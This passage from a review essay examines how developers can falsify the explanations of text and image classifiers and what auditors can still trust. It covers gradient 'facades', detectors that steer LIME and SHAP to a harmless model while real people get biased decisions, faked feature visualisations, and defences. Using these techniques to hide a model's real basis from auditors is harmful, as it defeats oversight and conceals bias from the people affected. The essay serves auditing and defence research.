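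In the sine example, the plain gradient gives 77 per cent of the attribution to token 1, which the original model ignores. But the facade's margin changes by only about 0.008 in total along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives token 1 a score of about 0.008 and token 2 a score of 3, which is the original model's entire margin.

That is the exact integral, but in practice the tool approximates it by adding up a limited number of points. With ten steps, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the points fall at arbitrary places on the wave, and token 1 gets a score of about −1.3, or a 30 per cent share once the sign is dropped. With 100 steps, its score is about 0.01. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in output and using more steps if they don't. Here the check would reveal the error, because the ten-step scores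 add up to 1.7 but the margin changed by 3.

Completeness constrains the sum of the attributions but not each token's score. Suppose the facade's margin were 5x₁ − 5x₂. It is zero at both the baseline and the input (1, 1), so its attributions must sum to zero, but token 1 still gets 5 and token 2 gets −5. In the merged model the scores are 5 and −2, and token 1 has 71 per cent of the attribution. This facade would, however, change predictions for inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. Anders and colleagues trained image networks whose Integrated Gradients heatmaps displayed the number 42, which shows that training can manipulate this method's explanations. Wang and colleagues trained their facades against the plain gradient formula, so their results don't show how well Integrated Gradients would work on a model with a facade trained to manipulate it.

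The regularised sentiment model may be a milder case of the same weakness. Its extra loss term penalises |∇ⱼL · xⱼ| for every token. Without the absolute values, these products add up to the rate at which the loss changes as all the embeddings shrink towards zero, and Integrated Gradients follows the same straight line. If regularisation flattens the loss along that line, the original model also has less change to distribute among the tokens, so the facade's small contribution counts for more. Wang and colleagues don't test this, and it wouldn't explain why SNLI was barely affected.

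Integrated Gradients can also mislead without any manipulation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers tests of how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether its output would rise or fall if one feature increased. It proves that for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no such test can be guaranteed to beat random guessing if it uses only attributions from a complete and linear method, such as Integrated Gradients. Two models can have identical attributions and behave in opposite ways near the input, because the attributions also depend on the models' behavior near the baseline, which can be far from the input. Increasing a feature with a positive score may therefore lower the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it.

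This is a worst-case theorem, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets of images and tables. The sine example illustrates the problem, because Integrated Gradients gives token 1 almost no credit even though a tiny change to its embedding moves the margin more than the same change to token 2. Integrated Gradients is the better choice for finding which token produced the score, and the plain gradient is better for measuring the effect of infinitesimal changes.

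### Why SmoothGrad did not

SmoothGrad would defeat the sine facade. The wave's slope changes sign every few thousandths, so the positive and negative slopes mostly cancel when averaged over noisy copies of the input. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their image maps beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies and noise of 0.01, token 1's average slope would typically be about 1, positive or negative, while token 2's would stay at 3.

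The trained facades misled SmoothGrad, so their slopes probably point the same way over at least the distance that the noise covers. Their predictions can still be nearly even. For example, a slope of 10 over a distance of 0.02 changes the margin by only 0.2, which is too little to alter most predictions. Wang and colleagues also found that the number of steps hardly affected their Integrated Gradients results, whereas it matters a great deal in the sine example. The sine is therefore only a partial model of a real facade, which seems to be smoother.

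SmoothGrad may have failed partly because the noise was weak. Wang and colleagues don't state how much they added. In the LSTM experiment, P@1 for the first token was 2.06 before the merge and 81.19 after it under both SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, so the noise apparently made almost no difference. For images, Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. A comparable amount might have blurred the facade's gradients more, though it might also have blurred the original model's.

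### Biases without an attack

Attribution methods can favour certain words and positions even when nobody has tampered with the model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by finetuning BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent relative, ten times each on randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas. They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest. Neither position nor token type carried information about the label, so an unbiased method should have ranked each position highest equally often.

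The bias score measures departure from this even spread, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. For BERT, the plain gradient scored between 0.39 and 0.53 for position on the three artificial datasets. Multiplying the gradient by the input, as Wang and colleagues do, lowered this to between 0.18 and 0.37. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.11 and 0.23, or between 0.17 and 0.31 when multiplied by the input. On ModernBERT, it also gave more weight to full stops than to commas. Some of this bias may come from the models, but the methods gave different results on the same models, so the models can't be the only source.

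Kamp and colleagues found biases towards certain positions and word types, which Wang and colleagues' two facades also manipulate, so a heatmap that highlights an opening word or a "the" is weak evidence of tampering. However, the biases were largest in classifiers that had learned nothing. Wang and colleagues' original sentiment model had learned its task, and the plain gradient ranked the first token highest in 8.3 per cent of its texts, compared with 99.5 per cent after the merge. On a real task, detecting statements about cause and effect, Kamp and colleagues' classifiers achieved F1 scores above 0.98 and the position biases were mostly small. Even so, Integrated Gradients' highest-ranked tokens for ModernBERT on this task included punctuation and determiners alongside verbs such as "made" and "change".

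## What an auditor can still trust

An auditor who has a model's weights could look for a facade in them. In the simplest merge, the facade appears as large blocks of zeros between two groups of weights. But Wang and colleagues note that a developer can disguise this pattern, and in preliminary experiments the disguise didn't affect their method. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a 2024 review of attacks on explanations, knew of no in-depth work on detecting models altered in this way. They assume that tools for finding backdoors, which detect anomalies in weights or neuron activity, would also work here, but they leave the question open.

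### Retraining the model

The auditor could also try to remove a facade without first finding it. Wang and colleagues suggest finetuning the model further or distilling it, which means training a new model to imitate its predictions. Distillation looks promising because the facade contributes almost nothing to the predictions that the new model learns from.

Either way, the auditor ends up with a different model. If the heatmaps change, it is unclear whether the auditor has removed a manipulation or changed what the model relies on. A regulator investigating a particular decision needs to know about the model that made it.

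A control experiment might help. The auditor could apply the same finetuning to several models known to be clean and see how much their heatmaps change. If the suspect model's P@1 for the first token fell from 99.5 to 8 while the clean models barely changed, finetuning alone probably wouldn't explain the drop. Wang and colleagues leave defences to future work, so this is untested, and a subtler facade would be harder to distinguish from the normal effects of finetuning.

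Noppel and Wressnegger discuss a related technique that alternates finetuning with pruning, which removes parts of the network. They expect it to remove hidden triggers that alter explanations, but they consider its effect unclear on manipulations that, like a facade, leave the predictions unchanged.

### Methods without gradients

Misleading gradients affect only explanation methods that use gradients. LIME, SHAP and Anchors instead run the model on altered inputs and use only its outputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to inputs that are close to the original. SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution across different subsets of features. Anchors searches for a few words that are enough to keep the prediction the same when the rest of the text changes.

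Wang and colleagues expect a facade to have no effect on these methods. They don't test this, but it should be true as long as the facade's predictions also stay nearly even on the altered texts.

A developer can fool LIME and SHAP in another way, which Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The inputs that LIME and SHAP create often look unlike real data, so the developer trains a detector to tell them apart. The detector sends real records to a biased classifier and artificial ones to a harmless classifier that uses features unrelated to race or gender. Real people therefore get biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly describe the harmless classifier.

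The attack's success depends on how good the detector is. Chauhan and colleagues repeated the attack on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using detectors with different F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. SHAP became gradually less reliable as F1 rose above about 0.5, while LIME held up until about 0.75 and then failed abruptly.

Their countermeasure, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. Its explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. But they tested SHLIME only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. They also didn't check whether it explains honest models as well as the two original methods do. Multiplying the scores could also cause problems, since two negative scores give a positive product.

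Other defences make the artificial inputs harder to recognise. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists five defences against this attack. Some generate more realistic records, and one discards abnormal records before computing the explanation. Researchers tested all five on tabular data and one also on images, but none on text.

Text may be harder to defend, because a sentence with missing words is easy to recognise. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* to manipulate a score called comprehensiveness. The score is the model's confidence in its prediction for the full text minus its confidence in that prediction without the highlighted words. If confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.3. A high score is supposed to mean that the explanation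 highlighted the words that mattered.

Hsia and colleagues trained a BERT detector to recognise texts with the highlighted words missing. Their system assigned zero confidence to the original prediction for those texts. It used the original model for full texts, so their predictions and explanations stayed the same. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with this manipulation, while LIME, the best of the tested methods without it, scored 0.38. An auditor therefore can't use such scores to choose between explanations of an untrusted model. The experiment also suggests that the attack on LIME and SHAP would work on text, because that attack needs a similar detector.

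An auditor with a specific suspicion can use natural-looking texts instead. To test the surgeon-or-physician classifier for gender bias, for example, the auditor could change "he" to "she" throughout a biography and see whether the prediction changes. A detector would have trouble telling the edited biography from an ordinary input, and a facade that barely affects predictions couldn't hide the result. But this tests only for biases the auditor has already thought of.

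### Combining several methods

Wang and colleagues recommend using several analysis methods that are as different as possible. Noppel and Wressnegger report that attacks usually target one explanation method and generally don't transfer to others, though some transfer between methods of the same family.

Averaging the heatmaps from several methods is one proposed defence. Baniecki and Biecek describe an example in which it resisted an altered image, but it would have failed in the biography experiment. Averaged over the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, gender pronouns received about 25 per cent more attribution than the average token before the merge and about 18 per cent less after it. Only Integrated Gradients still put pronouns above average, and the two manipulated methods outweighed it. Comparing the methods separately would have revealed this conflict, but explanation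 methods also often disagree about unmanipulated models, so a conflict is only a reason to investigate further.

Wang and colleagues left open whether a single model could fool every explanation method. The image networks of Anders and colleagues fooled three methods, all of them gradient-based. Dimanov and colleagues' retrained classifiers come closer to fooling every method, since Baniecki and Biecek list both gradient methods and SHAP among the classifiers' targets. However, those classifiers worked on tabular data, not text.

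A facade changes a classifier's gradients, while the attack on LIME and SHAP changes the classifier's response to artificial inputs, so a developer may be able to combine them. None of the works cited here reports a text classifier that combines them.

### Projecting the gradient

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that is easiest to manipulate. They project the gradient onto the surface where the data lie, which removes the directions that a model's predictions on real data don't constrain. Two models that agree on all real data then have the same projected gradient.

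In the loan example, taxes are always 0.4 times income, so the direction perpendicular to the surface is (0, 0.4, −1) in the coordinates (gender, income, taxes).

| Model | Weights before projection | Weights after projection | Gender's share before | Gender's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | 90% | 90% |
| Manipulated | (0.9, 400.1, −1,000) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | 0.1% | 90% |

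The shares are for the man with an income of 1, and the projection completely undoes the manipulation.

Nobody knows the exact surface for images, so Anders and colleagues estimated it. For simple pictures of digits and clothes, they fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training data. For the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, the neighbours were too far apart, so the team instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

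After projection, the heatmaps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar. Anders and colleagues also trained networks to falsify the projected heatmaps directly, but projected heatmaps were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones. The defence works against altered models because the projection depends only on the data, so the auditor needs data that the developer hasn't tampered with.

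The method probably can't be applied directly to text. Real texts are isolated points in the embedding space, so a strict projection would remove the entire gradient. The auditor could fit a surface through the embeddings of similar words, such as "good", "great" and "decent", but no real text lies between those points, and a developer could still choose the gradient there. The auditor could avoid this problem by replacing one word with another and measuring the change in the output, but this is no longer a gradient method.

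Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that explanations computed after training can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They say Anders and colleagues proved that no such method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. This overstates the theorem, which covers only the plain gradient, gradient times input and one related method. Anders and colleagues also offer projection as a partial remedy.

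### Training for stable explanations

Many proposed defences train a model so that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in its explanation. They mostly address attacks that alter the input rather than the model. Baniecki and Biecek list 21 defence papers and match 18 of them with attacks they might counter. Among the defences for gradient explanations, they match only one with an attack that alters the model. Wicker and colleagues proposed that defence and tested it on tabular data and images.

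*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) compared several such defences on CIFAR-10. The attacks altered images to manipulate GradCAM, a method that builds heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer. Ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, often worked better than defences designed for explanations. When the attacker tried to turn the heatmap into a square without changing the prediction, all three versions of ordinary adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

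This protection made the networks less accurate. The original networks classified at least 91.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 75 to 80 per cent after ordinary adversarial training. Hahnemann and colleagues couldn't explain why ordinary adversarial training worked so well.

These results offer little help against a facade because the suspected attacker is the developer, who also trains the model. An auditor who retrained the model would again be studying a different one. Stable explanations can also be inaccurate. Hahnemann and colleagues note that a network that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable, but its explanations would be meaningless. A facade that always highlights the first token comes close to this.

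Training can falsify explanations by accident. Some developers add a penalty that pushes heatmaps towards the features a person considers relevant, hoping the model will learn to use them. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this closely resembles deliberate manipulation. The model may have learned to use those features, or only its heatmaps may have changed.

### Other explanations and larger models

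Developers can also falsify explanations of a network's internal parts. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to activate one unit of a network strongly, and researchers use it to infer what that unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) modified an image classifier by adding a small circuit that distinguishes natural images from these synthetic ones. A unit could still respond to feathers in natural images, while its visualisation showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa.

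The detector was right 99.49 per cent of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues falsified every visualisation in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network almost identical visualisations without changing its accuracy. Like the attack on LIME and SHAP, both methods work because the tool tests the model on inputs unlike real data.

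More recent models are also vulnerable to altered inputs. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its heatmaps show which parts of an image best match a description. The researchers changed some of an image's pixels so that the heatmap highlighted the ground instead of a bench, while CLIP still predicted "bench".

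On a scale where 1 means no change, the overlap between the most highlighted regions before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet. It was 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, another photo collection, so the attack was much weaker there. Predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004.

This is only indirect evidence about facades in large language models, since CLIP doesn't generate text and Babadi and Karimipour didn't change its weights. No work cited here reports a facade-style test on a generative language model. Such models are usually Transformers that end in logits, so the merge should be possible in principle. But the facade would need nearly equal logits for every token in the vocabulary, not just for two or three classes.

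### Manipulated and ordinary models

The facade experiments show that a developer can deliberately make a model's gradients misleading. They don't test whether the gradients of ordinarily trained models are misleading, because Wang and colleagues assume that the original model's gradients are faithful and measure how far the merge moves explanations away from them. A researcher debugging their own model has no adversary to worry about and needs evidence about ordinary models.

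Geirhos and colleagues first showed that they could falsify feature visualisations. They then tested unmanipulated networks and found that these process the visualisations, which are synthetic images, largely along different paths from natural images. Their evidence that the method has problems in normal use comes from this second experiment, not from the manipulation.

Gradient-based heatmaps may be somewhat unreliable even without an attacker. Anders and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves a model's slopes essentially random in directions that point off the data surface, and they found that heatmaps were less noisy when projected onto that surface. Random slopes would add noise to a heatmap, but they wouldn't consistently highlight the first word, as a trained facade does.
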